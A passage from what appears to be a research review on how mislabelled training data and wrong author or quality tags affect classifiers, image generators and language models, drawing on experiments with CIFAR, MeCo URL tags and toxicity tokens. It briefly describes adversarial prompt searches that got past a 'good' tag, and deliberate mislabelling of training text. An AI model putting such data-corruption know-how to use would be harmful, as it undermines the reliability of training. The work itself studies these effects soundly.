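A learner that must misclassify fewer than 10% of positive and negative examples can therefore tolerate at most about 9% malicious errors, regardless of its algorithm or how much data it has. If it must misclassify fewer than 1%, the limit is just under 1%.

Kearns and Li also prove that if the learner sees only positive examples, the limit is again a/(1 + a), even when the errors are random. A learner with both positive and negative examples can compare them and find out which items are usually labelled "no". Without negative examples, it cannot tell an uncommon but genuine positive from a mistake. The documents under a partly wrong tag are similar to a sample of only positive examples, some of them mistaken. The comparison is loose, because a language model also sees documents with other tags and because the limit applies to the least favorable case. Still, the result shows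 that the tolerance for almost 50% random errors applies to learners whose task is to separate two kinds of example.

### Why the likeliest label survives

A classifier usually reports whichever label it considers most probable. Suppose that 60% of the training labels on a certain kind of photograph are "dog" and 40% are, wrongly, "cat". An ideal classifier learns these frequencies, errors included, but answers "dog" every time because that label is more probable. If it drew its answer at random from the learned probabilities, it would answer "cat" 40% of the time.

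A generator normally draws its outputs at random, so an ideal one asked for dogs produces mislabelled cats as often as they appear under the dog label in its training data. The difference in tolerance comes less from what the two models have learned than from how people use the results.

The share of wrong labels a classifier can tolerate also depends on how the errors are spread. With two possible labels, the correct one remains the most common only if fewer than half are wrong. With ten possible labels and errors spread evenly over the other nine, it remains the most common until 90% are wrong, and with 100 possible labels until 99% are wrong.

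This arithmetic helps explain a well-known result. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) reports that a classifier trained on images of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, still got more than 90% of new digits right. If the 100 random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about ten of them happen to be correct. The right label then appears 11 times out of 101, and each wrong label appears ten times. With enough data, a network can detect this small difference and answer correctly nearly every time. A generator that learned the same data perfectly and was sampled in the ordinary way would produce the requested digit only about 11% of the time.

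Lowering a language model's temperature does not reliably make it as tolerant of wrong labels as a classifier, because the most likely tokens may not come from the more likely kind of author.

### The same errors in classifiers and generators

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested classifiers and generators on the same images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each time an image came up in training, its label had a fixed chance, the flip rate, of being replaced with a random other class. Because the classes are equally large and the errors are spread evenly, the flip rate equals the wrong share ε.

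Peng and Jin lengthened training as they added errors, so that every model saw the same number of correct labels. When half the labels were wrong, they trained for twice as long. Any decline therefore came from the errors, not from a shortage of correct examples.

The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, a common design for recognizing images, and the generators were diffusion models with 15.7 million parameters. To score a generator, Peng and Jin requested images from randomly chosen classes and measured the percentage that a classifier trained on clean labels assigned to the requested class. Few other studies of label errors directly test whether a generator's images match the requested class.

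The table also gives a simple prediction from the mixture formula, (1 − ε) times the score with clean labels. All figures are percentages.

| Wrong share | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-10 generator | Predicted for generator | CIFAR-100 classifier | CIFAR-100 generator | Predicted for generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 94.1 | – | 79.0 | 65.2 | – |
| 9.1 | 95.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 59.3 |
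| 23.1 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 38.9 | 50.2 |
| 33.3 | 89.2 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 30.4 | 43.5 |
| 50 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 47.0 | 61.7 | 17.0 | 32.6 |

When 9.1% of the labels were wrong, the CIFAR-10 classifier lost 0.2 points and the generator lost 9.9. When half were wrong, the classifier was still right 85% of the time, while the generator produced the requested class only 41% of the time.

The quality of the generators' images hardly fell. Peng and Jin measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. As label errors rose from none to 50%, FID rose from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. The models were mostly producing good images of the wrong class. A developer who checked only the quality of a tagged language model's writing could miss the same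 failure.

Classifiers also needed plenty of data to tolerate errors this well. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8% when half of the labels were wrong and training ran longer. Peng and Jin attribute the increase to the longer training. With a fixed training budget, accuracy fell to 71.1%. On a subset with 100 classes, it fell from 64.5% to 45.9% despite the longer training. These results fit Angluin and Laird's theory, in which errors raise the amount of data a learner needs.

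Peng and Jin then made the errors systematic by always replacing the correct class with the next one on the list, so that every mislabelled image of class 3 became class 4. With a third of the labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% under random errors. With half of them wrong, accuracy fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% under random errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 33.4%, compared with 61.7% under random errors.

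The paper attributes the collapse to the consistent push that such errors give the parameters during training. Label counts explain it more simply, and also show why it comes so late. The right label is more common than its neighbor until the error rate reaches 50%. At that point the two are tied, so even an ideal classifier can only guess between them. Guessing would halve the 94.2% accuracy reached with clean labels to about 47%, which is not far above the actual result.

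This matters for an author tag with only two values, human and AI, because every mistake then favors the same wrong answer. The large margins found in image collections with 100 or 1,000 classes therefore do not apply. Peng and Jin's systematic errors were also milder than a real detector's in one respect, because any image in a class was equally likely to get the wrong label. They tested these errors only on classifiers. For a generator, the mixture formula predicts as many wrong images as with random errors, but all from the neighboring class.

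### Why the generators did worse than predicted

The mixture formula predicted a large decline, but the actual decline was larger, by 1 to 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 5 points with 9.1% of the labels wrong and nearly 16 with half of them wrong.

If we divide each score by the score with clean labels, the odds of a wrong image are 1.2 to 1.3 times the predicted odds on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to 2.8 times on CIFAR-100. If the CIFAR-100 factor of about 2 also held for rare errors, 1% wrong labels would lead to about 2% wrong outputs. Nobody has checked this, since the lowest error rate in the experiment was 9.1%.

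One likely reason is that the networks relied less on the labels. Labels with many errors carry less information about the images, so a network gains less by using them. By Peng and Jin's formula for the information that labels lose through random errors, a CIFAR-10 label that is wrong half the time keeps about 22% of its information about the true class. A small network might then leave part of the label's effect unlearned and produce some images almost regardless of the requested class. The CIFAR-100 result at 50% errors is what we would see if half of the images followed the mixture and the other half did not depend on the label.

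CIFAR-100 probably fared worse because it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The formula does not explain the difference, because CIFAR-100's labels keep more of their information, about 35%. If the shortage of examples is the cause, errors could harm rare tags more than the mixture formula predicts, while the effect on a tag that appears on millions of documents would be closer to the prediction.

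The way diffusion models generate images may also contribute. Na and colleagues argue that a model follows a blend of right and wrong classes early in generation, which leads to both mismatched and poorer images. An imperfect model could drift toward the wrong class more often than a perfect one, which would recover from the blend and end up with the right proportions. If this is the main cause, the extra decline might not occur in language models, which write one token at a time.

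The scoring could also exaggerate the effect. Multiplying by the clean score assumes that the scoring classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every generator's images. If generators trained on wrong labels produce less typical dogs, the classifier will misclassify more of them. FID might not reveal this, because it compares all the images together rather than class by class.

The extra decline is not inevitable. Thekumparampil and colleagues trained a different type of generator on handwritten digits and found that, without any correction for label errors, its accuracy was "approximately 1 − α". They define α as the share of labels that are right, but the formula makes sense only if α is the share that are wrong, because otherwise a generator trained on perfect labels would never produce the requested digit. Read this way, the result matches the simple prediction.

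### Why corrupted text is a different problem

Peng and Jin describe language models as "remarkably resilient", which suggests that they may also tolerate wrong tags. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on about nine billion tokens of web text. In the noisiest run, they replaced half of the tokens the model had to predict with tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary of 50,257, but kept the preceding text it read clean. The model's loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

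The rise of 0.72 is close to the 0.69 that the mixture formula predicts for a model that has fully learned the errors. Such a model gives half of its probability to real continuations and spreads the other half over the whole vocabulary, so each real token has half of its former probability. This adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69, to the loss. The same reasoning predicts an average loss of about 7.55 on the corrupted training data, and the actual loss was 7.58.

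The model therefore learned the noise almost perfectly, and its apparent resilience depends on how the user chooses tokens. Always taking the likeliest token removes the noise, because each random token has a probability of only about 0.001%. But if the user samples at the ordinary temperature, about half the tokens will be random, and the chance of 20 tokens in a row without a random one is about one in a million. This is a deduction from the losses, since Peng and Jin did not report samples of the model's text.

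The losses are also evidence that random errors don't simply cancel. Peng and Jin compared gradients, the parameter changes computed from each training example, in an untrained GPT-2. Gradients from clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical directions. Those from corrupted examples had a similarity of 0.001, so they partly cancelled when added up over many examples. This helps training stay on course, and in the noisiest run Peng and Jin had to use batches 12 times as large to keep it stable. But the model still learned how common the errors were. Gradients from wrongly tagged chatbot documents would also cancel much less than those from random tokens, because the documents resemble one another.

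Noise affects the loss much less when it comes as whole documents. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of the same size on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens, to imitate pages garbled by decoding errors. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when these sequences made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. By comparison, replacing 23% of the target tokens in Peng and Jin's experiment raised the loss by about 10% under a fixed training budget.

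A model can tell from the first few tokens whether a page is garbled, and so whether to expect more random tokens, but it can't anticipate a random token in the middle of a good sentence. Wrongly tagged chatbot documents are more like garbled pages in this respect, which is why they are hard to detect from the loss. Yet an ideal model trained on Ru and colleagues' noisiest data would still write gibberish about a fifth of the time if it started without a prompt.

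Their other tests were mostly reassuring. On four text-classification benchmarks, the clean model averaged 71.2% accuracy and the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%. The models trained with noise also had lower losses than the clean model on text from arXiv and Wikipedia. One variant drew its random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary. Its loss on clean text was lower than with the ordinary noise, but its accuracy fell to 69.8%, so loss was a poor guide to performance even here.

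Peng and Jin also tried more realistic errors. They trained one small model to translate English into German and another to summarize news articles, with 287,113 examples each. In half of the examples, they replaced the whole target text with the output of a barely trained model. The loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summaries. They conclude that long inputs protect a model from errors in its targets, since an article contains much more information than a sentence. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the summarizer started from a higher loss. In absolute terms, the loss rose by 0.80 per token for translation and 0.61 for summaries.

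Both are far above the ideal limit of 0.69 for an entire text. The substitutions also removed half of the correct examples, which probably caused much of the damage. Wrong tags would do less of this kind of harm, because a mislabelled chatbot document usually does not displace a human-written one from the corpus.

None of these experiments altered a tag. Corrupting tokens changes the text the model learns to write, whereas a wrong tag leaves the text intact and changes what the tag stands for. Class-conditional image generators are a much closer comparison. Peng and Jin's explanation of their results supports this comparison. They argue that models are fragile when a short condition, such as a class label, must control a complicated output. An author tag is also a short condition on a long output.

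### Does slight corruption help?

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, report that some mislabelling can improve image generators. They trained more than 50 models, some on ImageNet with class labels and others on about three million web images with captions. In the corrupted versions of the data, between 2.5% and 20% of the labels or captions belonged to the wrong image. Corruption of up to 7.5% improved the images on most measures. More corruption usually made the results worse again, though some were still better than with clean data. The benefit also appeared in other types of diffusion model, when the errors were less random, and after further training on a new task.

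The evidence on models with class labels concerns only the quality and variety of their images. FID compares the whole set of generated images with real ones. The inception score is higher when a classifier can identify each image confidently and the set covers many classes. Precision and recall measure how realistic the images are and how much of the real variety they cover. None of these measures compares an image with the label that the user requested, so a model that swapped cats and dogs would get the same scores as one that generated both correctly.

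Chen and colleagues did test how well the caption models followed their prompts. They used the CLIP score, in which a separate model rates how well an image matches its prompt, and slight corruption raised the score. This is evidence against the view that any mislabelling weakens control. But the score is an average over 50,000 images, so it can rise if most images match their prompts a little better while a few percent match much worse. The samples also all used guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect and could suppress some of the errors.

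These findings can be reconciled with Peng and Jin's. With 5% of the labels wrong, a generator could make better images overall and still give the wrong class about 5% of the time. But Peng and Jin found that FID, a measure of image quality, got slightly worse on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 9.1% errors.

Chen and colleagues argue that perfectly clean labels let a model stick too closely to its training images, while a little noise makes it cover more of the space between them. In their mathematical argument, they blur the correct label by adding a small random disturbance to the list of numbers that represents it, rather than swapping it for a wrong one. Training with this method improved FID on ImageNet from 9.44 to 6.91, so noise can help without mislabelling anything. The benefit may be smaller in language-model pretraining, where models usually train on each document only a few times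 and have less opportunity to memorize it.

*Noise Your Prompt* (Jung, 2026) applies a similar method to diffusion language models, which generate text by starting from noise and refining all the tokens of an answer together. The prompt normally stays clean during training, but Jung added noise to it in a large fraction of the training examples and kept it clean when the model was in use. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the share of correct solutions rose from 3.7% to 24.7%. On a chess puzzle with several solutions, the models found 74% of them instead of 51%. News summaries improved somewhat, but open-ended dialogue did not.

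Sudoku tests whether a model follows its prompt, because a solution has to fit the given digits. But the model was trained on blurred versions of the right digits, not on wrong ones. It was also given a number for how blurred they were and had to reconstruct the originals, so it could learn to rely on a prompt less when the prompt was noisier. When Jung trained the model without any clean prompts, it solved none of the hard puzzles. A wrong tag comes with no number for how unreliable it is. The closest equivalent to blurring for tagged documents would be to replace some correct tags with vaguer ones, such as "author uncertain", which would create missing tags instead of wrong ones.

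## What experiments with URLs, source labels and control codes show

The mixture formula would be easy to test directly. A developer could train the same model several times, moving a larger share of the tags onto the wrong documents each time, then generate text after the trusted tag and count how many outputs were of the wrong kind. Nobody appears to have published such a test, whether with URLs, source names, author types or quality codes. The computing required is a poor explanation, since the main MeCo run took Gao and colleagues 1,536 GPU-hours, or about two days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, and models a tenth the size of the one they trained also learn to follow tags.

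In the published experiments, tags are correct, vague, missing, or assigned by an automatic scorer with an unknown error rate. These experiments are good evidence of how strongly models rely on tags, but conclusions drawn from them about wrong tags are mostly inference.

### Wrong tags in the prompt

The closest published test corrupts the tags after training. *MAPLE* trained models on news articles that began with a URL, a country and a continent. The test questions, such as which agency publishes the census, have different answers in different countries. The researchers attached metadata for the wrong place to 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the questions. Accuracy fell as more questions had wrong metadata, but the accuracy of a model that used no metadata hardly changed.

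The model therefore follows a tag even when the tag is wrong. This result doesn't show how wrong tags in training affect the model, and they could have the opposite effect. A model trained only on correct tags has seen no evidence that tags can be wrong. By the odds formula, a model trained with some wrong tags should more often follow the prompt when it conflicts with the tag.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* includes an example in which the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" was paired with a mismatched tag, for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. The model first gave a sensible reason, that the assassins feared for their own power, and then wrote about Roman clothing. With strong guidance, which exaggerated the tag's effect fourfold, the tag changed the facts as well as the style, and the model wrote that Caesar died because "he wore too much jewelry".

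Much of a tag's effect can come from the ordinary meaning of its words. *MAPLE* measured how often changing the country in the prompt switched a model's preference from the first country's right answer to the second's. With three billion parameters, the model trained with tags switched correctly for 24.1% of question pairs and the model trained without them for 21.4%, so nearly nine tenths of the effect required no training on tags. With one billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Each model was trained only once, so the differences could partly be chance.

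The prompts in this test named the country in plain words, and any model trained on news has learned what "Sri Lanka" means. The tag "written by a human" also has an ordinary meaning, which may similarly limit the harm from applying it to the wrong documents, while an arbitrary code would have no such protection. The size of this effect is unknown, since nobody has trained a model on wrong tags of both kinds, plain words and arbitrary codes.

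*MAPLE*'s metadata were not perfectly consistent. About 35.4% of the URLs ended in a country's domain, such as .uk, and 35.0% ended in one that matched the country tag, so the two disagreed for roughly one in 90 of the URLs with such an ending. Some of these mismatches may be legitimate, for example if an Irish newspaper publishes on a .uk site. Their effect on the model is unknown, because no run used corrected metadata with both tags.

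### Steering with real and invented addresses

Gao and colleagues tested steering on multiple-choice questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. They put a web address before each question, either that of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts, or that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
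|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model scored higher with the trivia address than with the 4chan address on all four benchmarks, by up to 7.3 points. The smallest differences from the untagged scores could be chance, since Gao and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. The addresses still steered the model after the cooldown, the last tenth of training, which had no tags.

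Scores like these would probably change little even if a good many pages were mislabelled. A multiple-choice test uses only the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so, as with a classifier, errors in the tags affect the result only if they change which answer that is. If a tenth of the pages tagged as Fact Monster's had really come from 4chan, then by the mixture formula about a tenth of the pages the model wrote after this tag would read like 4chan, but the most probable answer to a trivia question would seldom change.

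A test on freely written text is more informative. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. With the tag "en.wikipedia.org", MeCo's passages were several times less toxic than those of an ordinary model without a tag. The same tag also reduced the toxicity of the ordinary model's passages, though by a smaller amount, so here too some of the effect came from what the words already meant.

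This method could measure fairly small shares of wrongly tagged documents. If 1% of the documents with a tag were of the wrong kind, an ideal model would produce about 41 such passages in 4,096, or about four if the share were 0.1%. The experimenter would need to recognize the wrong kind reliably and sample at a temperature of 1. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which can hide a rare kind of document or make it look more common than it is.

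Gao and colleagues also invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, to suit their ten benchmarks. These raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. MeCo's gain is small, but Gao and colleagues did not try other invented addresses.

No training document carries an invented address, so none can be mislabelled with it. The model has to infer the address's meaning from familiar parts, such as "fact" and "quiz". Wrong tags could therefore affect prompts that use a different tag. If many quiz sites carried chatbot text, an invented quiz address would presumably lead the model to produce chatbot text too. A single mislabelled site should make little difference when the model infers the address's meaning from hundreds of others.

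### Renamed, vague and missing tags

Gao and colleagues also trained MeCo models with several other kinds of tag. None of these runs deliberately included wrong tags, but they are often the best available evidence of what a tag contributes.

| Tag in training | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
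| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Ending of the domain only | org | 56.2 |
| Most common 0.2% of domains | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.4 |
| Most common 2% of domains | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.3 |

The experiment with random strings gave each domain the same string throughout, which renamed the groups without moving any documents between them. All Wikipedia pages still shared one tag, and no page had another site's tag, so the results don't show that wrong tags are harmless. Shuffling the strings among documents would have tested wrong tags, but it would also have destroyed the grouping that Gao and colleagues think makes tags useful.

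The ending "org" is true but vague. It covers charities, encyclopedias and discussion boards, and the model kept only about half of the improvement over ordinary training. A tag that is often wrong also gives the model little information about the document. But unlike a user who asks for "org", who should expect a mixture of sites, a user who asks for "written by a human" does not expect a mixture of human and chatbot writing.

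The last two rows show runs in which Gao and colleagues marked about 58% and about 35% of the text "unknown". The missing tags reduced the benefit a little, but the two runs had nearly identical scores. Only the less common sites lost their tags, rather than a random selection, so the model could learn that "unknown" meant a small site.

The topics come closest to naturally noisy tags. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, read up to the first 1,024 tokens of each document and wrote a short phrase describing it. A model of that size presumably made some mistakes, yet training with its topics worked as well as training with domain names, within the margin of error. The mistakes would mostly be systematic, because similar documents would tend to get the same wrong phrase. If the labeler called popular science books "physics textbook", the new model would learn to use the phrase more broadly.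 Its predictions would be just as good, but a user who wanted a textbook might get popular science.

Such problems would be very hard to detect in the scores, because tagging improved them by only one point. If wrong tags reduced this benefit in proportion to their number, making 10% of the tags wrong would lower the score by 0.1 points, which is the standard deviation that Gao and colleagues found when they repeated only the end of a run. Even completely random tags might lower the score by no more than one point, unless they made the model worse than one trained without tags.

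### Which metadata help

Two studies from EPFL help show how much information a tag needs. Both trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, leaving the tag empty 10% of the time. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared three kinds of metadata. Given five worked examples per question, models averaged 47.8 when trained with full URLs, 46.7 with categories for topic and format, 46.6 with scores for educational quality, and 46.7 without tags.

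Coarse rounding explains the poor result with quality scores better than mislabelling does. The scores came from a classifier that imitates Llama 3's ratings, so some were presumably wrong. But *Beyond URLs* used the same scores, errors included, and varied only the rounding. The average was 46.6 with scores rounded to whole numbers and 47.3 with one more digit. The corpus contained only pages rated 3 or higher, so the rounded score had just three values and distinguished few documents from one another.

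*Beyond URLs* also tested tags that contained no information. When the same five meaningless tokens came before the documents, the average rose to 47.1, a gain 40% as large as the gain from full URLs. The model had learned to use the tokens in its own way. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the patterns of attention to these five differed between text of high, medium and low quality. In another run, the tag was only the opening part of the URL, such as "https://", and the average did not improve, at 46.6. Because uninformative tags can help a little, a developer who saw a small improvement could not infer that the tags were right.

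In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding the quality score to the URL lowered the average from 47.8 to 46.1, which is worse than using no tags. *Beyond URLs* combined URLs with the finer scores and found that the model learned faster early in training but ended up about the same as without tags. The suggested explanation is that the two kinds of tag divide the documents into conflicting groups. These results are surprising, because a model could in principle ignore one of the tags. They suggest that adding a second tag can cancel the benefit of the first even when both are correct, so a drop in the score is not clear evidence of mislabelling either.

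The training recipe is also uncertain. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did not reproduce MeCo's improvement, as MeCo and ordinary training both averaged 46.7. Mixing tagged and untagged documents throughout training did work in that paper. Gao and colleagues had found that mixing worked but a separate cooldown was slightly better. Differences in the corpora and evaluation software may explain the disagreement.

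Results for full URLs may also not apply to author tags. The end of an address often summarizes the page, so a model can predict some of the text by copying from it. *Beyond URLs* tested the parts separately and got 47.2 with the domain and 46.9 with the rest of the address, compared with 47.7 for the full URL. If a guide to income tax had the address of a page about slugs, the mismatch would be obvious from the first sentence, and a model could learn to ignore the address. An author tag doesn't indicate the topic, so a model could detect a wrong one only from the style or quality of the writing. Wrong URLs may therefore do less harm than wrong author tags, although no experiment has compared them.

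*URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tested steering. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history on a scale from 1 to 10. Putting a suitable tag before the prompt changed the average rating by at most 0.31 points in any of the six comparisons. Guidance raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. A topic tag added little information because the prompts already revealed the topic.

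The quality tag gave mixed results in this test. On history prompts, the tagged model scored 6.45 when guided toward "Quality Score: 5", but an ordinary model with the same guidance scored 7.04. On health prompts, the tagged model scored higher, 8.69 to 8.09. Training on these quality scores therefore gave no consistent advantage over relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. Wrong scores could be one reason, but so could the narrow range of quality in the corpus.

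### Tags and short prompts

By the odds formula, an ideal model uses the prompt to judge whether a tag is right. Higuchi and colleagues found that training with tags can make a model worse at the inference this requires. They generated each artificial sequence from one of 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. The tag revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. They hid the tags on half of the training sequences and all of the test sequences. The table shows the percentage of the models' completions that were grammatical.

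| Choices revealed by the tag in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

After five tokens, the models trained with the more detailed tags failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden choices from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, these classifiers did no better than chance for the models whose tags had revealed three or five choices. The gap had largely closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

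Their explanation is that a model must learn both to identify a text's source and to predict how text from that source continues. When a tag gives the source, the model practices only the prediction. It has to learn to identify sources from the untagged half of the data, and it learns this less well.

Experiments with ordinary language give some support for this. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training with URLs raised the average score by 1.1 points with five worked examples in the prompt, but by only 0.2 with none. *Beyond URLs* found no weakness with longer texts. Classifiers reading a model's internal activity after up to 100 tokens were best at telling 13 *Guardian* writers apart when the model had trained with URLs or detailed topics.

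Higuchi and colleagues studied missing tags, so their results apply only indirectly to wrong ones. Every tag in their data was correct, so checking tags against the text would not have improved the model's predictions. If some tags had been wrong, training would have rewarded this checking, but it is unclear how well the model would have learned to do it from a short prompt.

The results are more encouraging for a simple author tag than for a URL. A tag with the two values "human" and "AI" resembles the tag that revealed one choice, which hardly affected average performance on five-token prompts, although that average varied a lot, with a reported spread of 15.9 points. A URL identifies its source much more narrowly, so it is more like the detailed tags.

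### Quality codes from automatic scorers

Some developers have used a program to tag text by how desirable it is. Such programs make mistakes, so the developers unintentionally trained models on some wrong tags. Their results include how much bad output the models still produced when given the good tag, which looks like a measure of the damage from the wrong tags.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored the toxicity of each sentence with the Detoxify classifier, then used a special token to mark the sentence as good if its score was low enough and as bad otherwise. Passages from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Passages from a model trained with these tokens averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high, when the good token was placed at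 the start.

The tags and the output scores both came from Detoxify. By its standard, none of the sentences tagged as good were toxic, so none of those tags were wrong. The ratio of the second number to the first, about 8%, therefore doesn't measure the share of good tags that were wrong. An ideal model would have written only sentences that met the same standard. The listed cutoff of 0.00056 makes sense only as a maximum toxicity score, and the average output scored about twice that.

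In a second experiment, Korbak and colleagues used another program to find personal information, such as names and email addresses, and marked a sentence as good only if the program found none. By the program's standard, every good tag in the training data was therefore correct. The model's output under the good token still averaged 0.0013 detections per character, or roughly one every 770 characters.

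Part of the explanation is how Korbak and colleagues generated the text. In training, 99% of sentences had a token in front of them. In these two tests, they put the good token before the first sentence and prevented the model from writing any more of these tokens. Later sentences therefore had no tag, so the good token had less influence on them. A small model may also fail to learn the distinction fully. Detoxify rated single sentences in training but whole passages of up to 128 tokens in the test, and its scores for the two may not be comparable.

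The remaining toxicity could also understate how many tags are wrong. If Detoxify fails to recognize a particular insult, sentences with that insult get the good tag, the model learns to write them, and Detoxify rates the output as harmless. Thousands of sentences could then have the good tag wrongly without raising the toxicity score. To find such errors, people or an independent classifier would have to check both the tagged sentences and the output.

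Gao and colleagues avoided this circularity because their tag was a web address and they used Detoxify only to score the output. But toxic output after the Wikipedia tag would not prove that any tags were wrong either. Real Wikipedia pages quote insults and discuss slurs, and Detoxify may score those pages as toxic.

Hostile prompts weakened the good tag considerably. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that elicited toxic replies. The most effective prompt they list for the tagged model was the start of an insult, and the replies had an average toxicity score of 0.16, compared with 0.0011 without a prompt. The ordinary model's worst prompts led to an average of 0.96. Sentences opening with such insults would almost never have had the good tag in training, so the model had almost no examples showing whether to follow the tag or the insult.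 A tag can therefore fail for some prompts even when it was always applied correctly in training.

Korbak and colleagues also found that tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. This is probably the closest their work comes to evidence on wrong tags. A forum thread with one insult might be good on average, so a document-level tag would mark the insult as good too. Tagging each sentence avoids such errors. But it also repeats the tag more often during training, which alone could have strengthened the tag's effect.

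Missing tags did little harm in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, as in Gao and colleagues'. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unmarked at random, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely changed how much undesirable text it wrote. They add that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by tagging only a fraction of the training data.

*Safety Pretraining* marks only unsafe passages, so an unsafe passage without a tag is in effect mislabeled as safe. If a model trained this way writes something harmful without the warning token, the automatic scorer may have missed similar passages in training, the model may have learned the distinction poorly, or the prompt may have been unlike anything in the training data. The scorer's error rate would help distinguish these explanations, but even an exact rate would not show how much harmful output a model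 would produce with perfect tags. Measuring that would require comparing models that differ only in the number of tagging errors in their training data.

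## Training runs that mislabel documents on purpose

Several research groups have deliberately put wrong labels on training text. Some wanted to know whether a model learns to believe one source more than another. Others wanted to keep a subject such as medicine out of a model, and tested what happens when the program that identifies text on that subject makes mistakes. None of them tested a tag that steers what a model writes, such as "written by a human", so the results apply only partly to such tags.

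### Learning which source to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom had invented aliases. One training example might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers in the other examples, while those with the second tag never did.

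A second stage of training tested whether the model had learned the difference between the tags. It introduced new people under new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but included no questions, and every definition was now correct. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

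These tags mark a statement as true, whereas an author tag gives a text's source. Users of a tag-conditioned model put the tag in the prompt, but the test questions here had no tag. The tags had their effect during training, when they influenced which statements the model learned, so a wrong tag could teach the model a falsehood that affects its answers to any prompt.

In the main experiment, each tag perfectly predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then varied α, the share of the reliable tag's definitions that agreed with the answers and of the unreliable tag's definitions that disagreed. Each tag was therefore wrong for 1 − α of its definitions. At an α of 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them and went by whether a definition agreed with the answers. The difference between the tags' effects grew as α rose. At 95%,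 the tag influenced the model more than agreement with the answers did. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one.

### Why a reliable tag makes its errors more persuasive

Probability theory predicts this pattern. If a fraction ε of the statements in documents with a given tag are false, the tag alone gives odds of (1 − ε)/ε that a statement is true. An ideal reader rejects the statement only if the contrary evidence is stronger than these odds.

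| Wrong share | Odds that a tagged statement is true | False statements per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50,000 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 100 |

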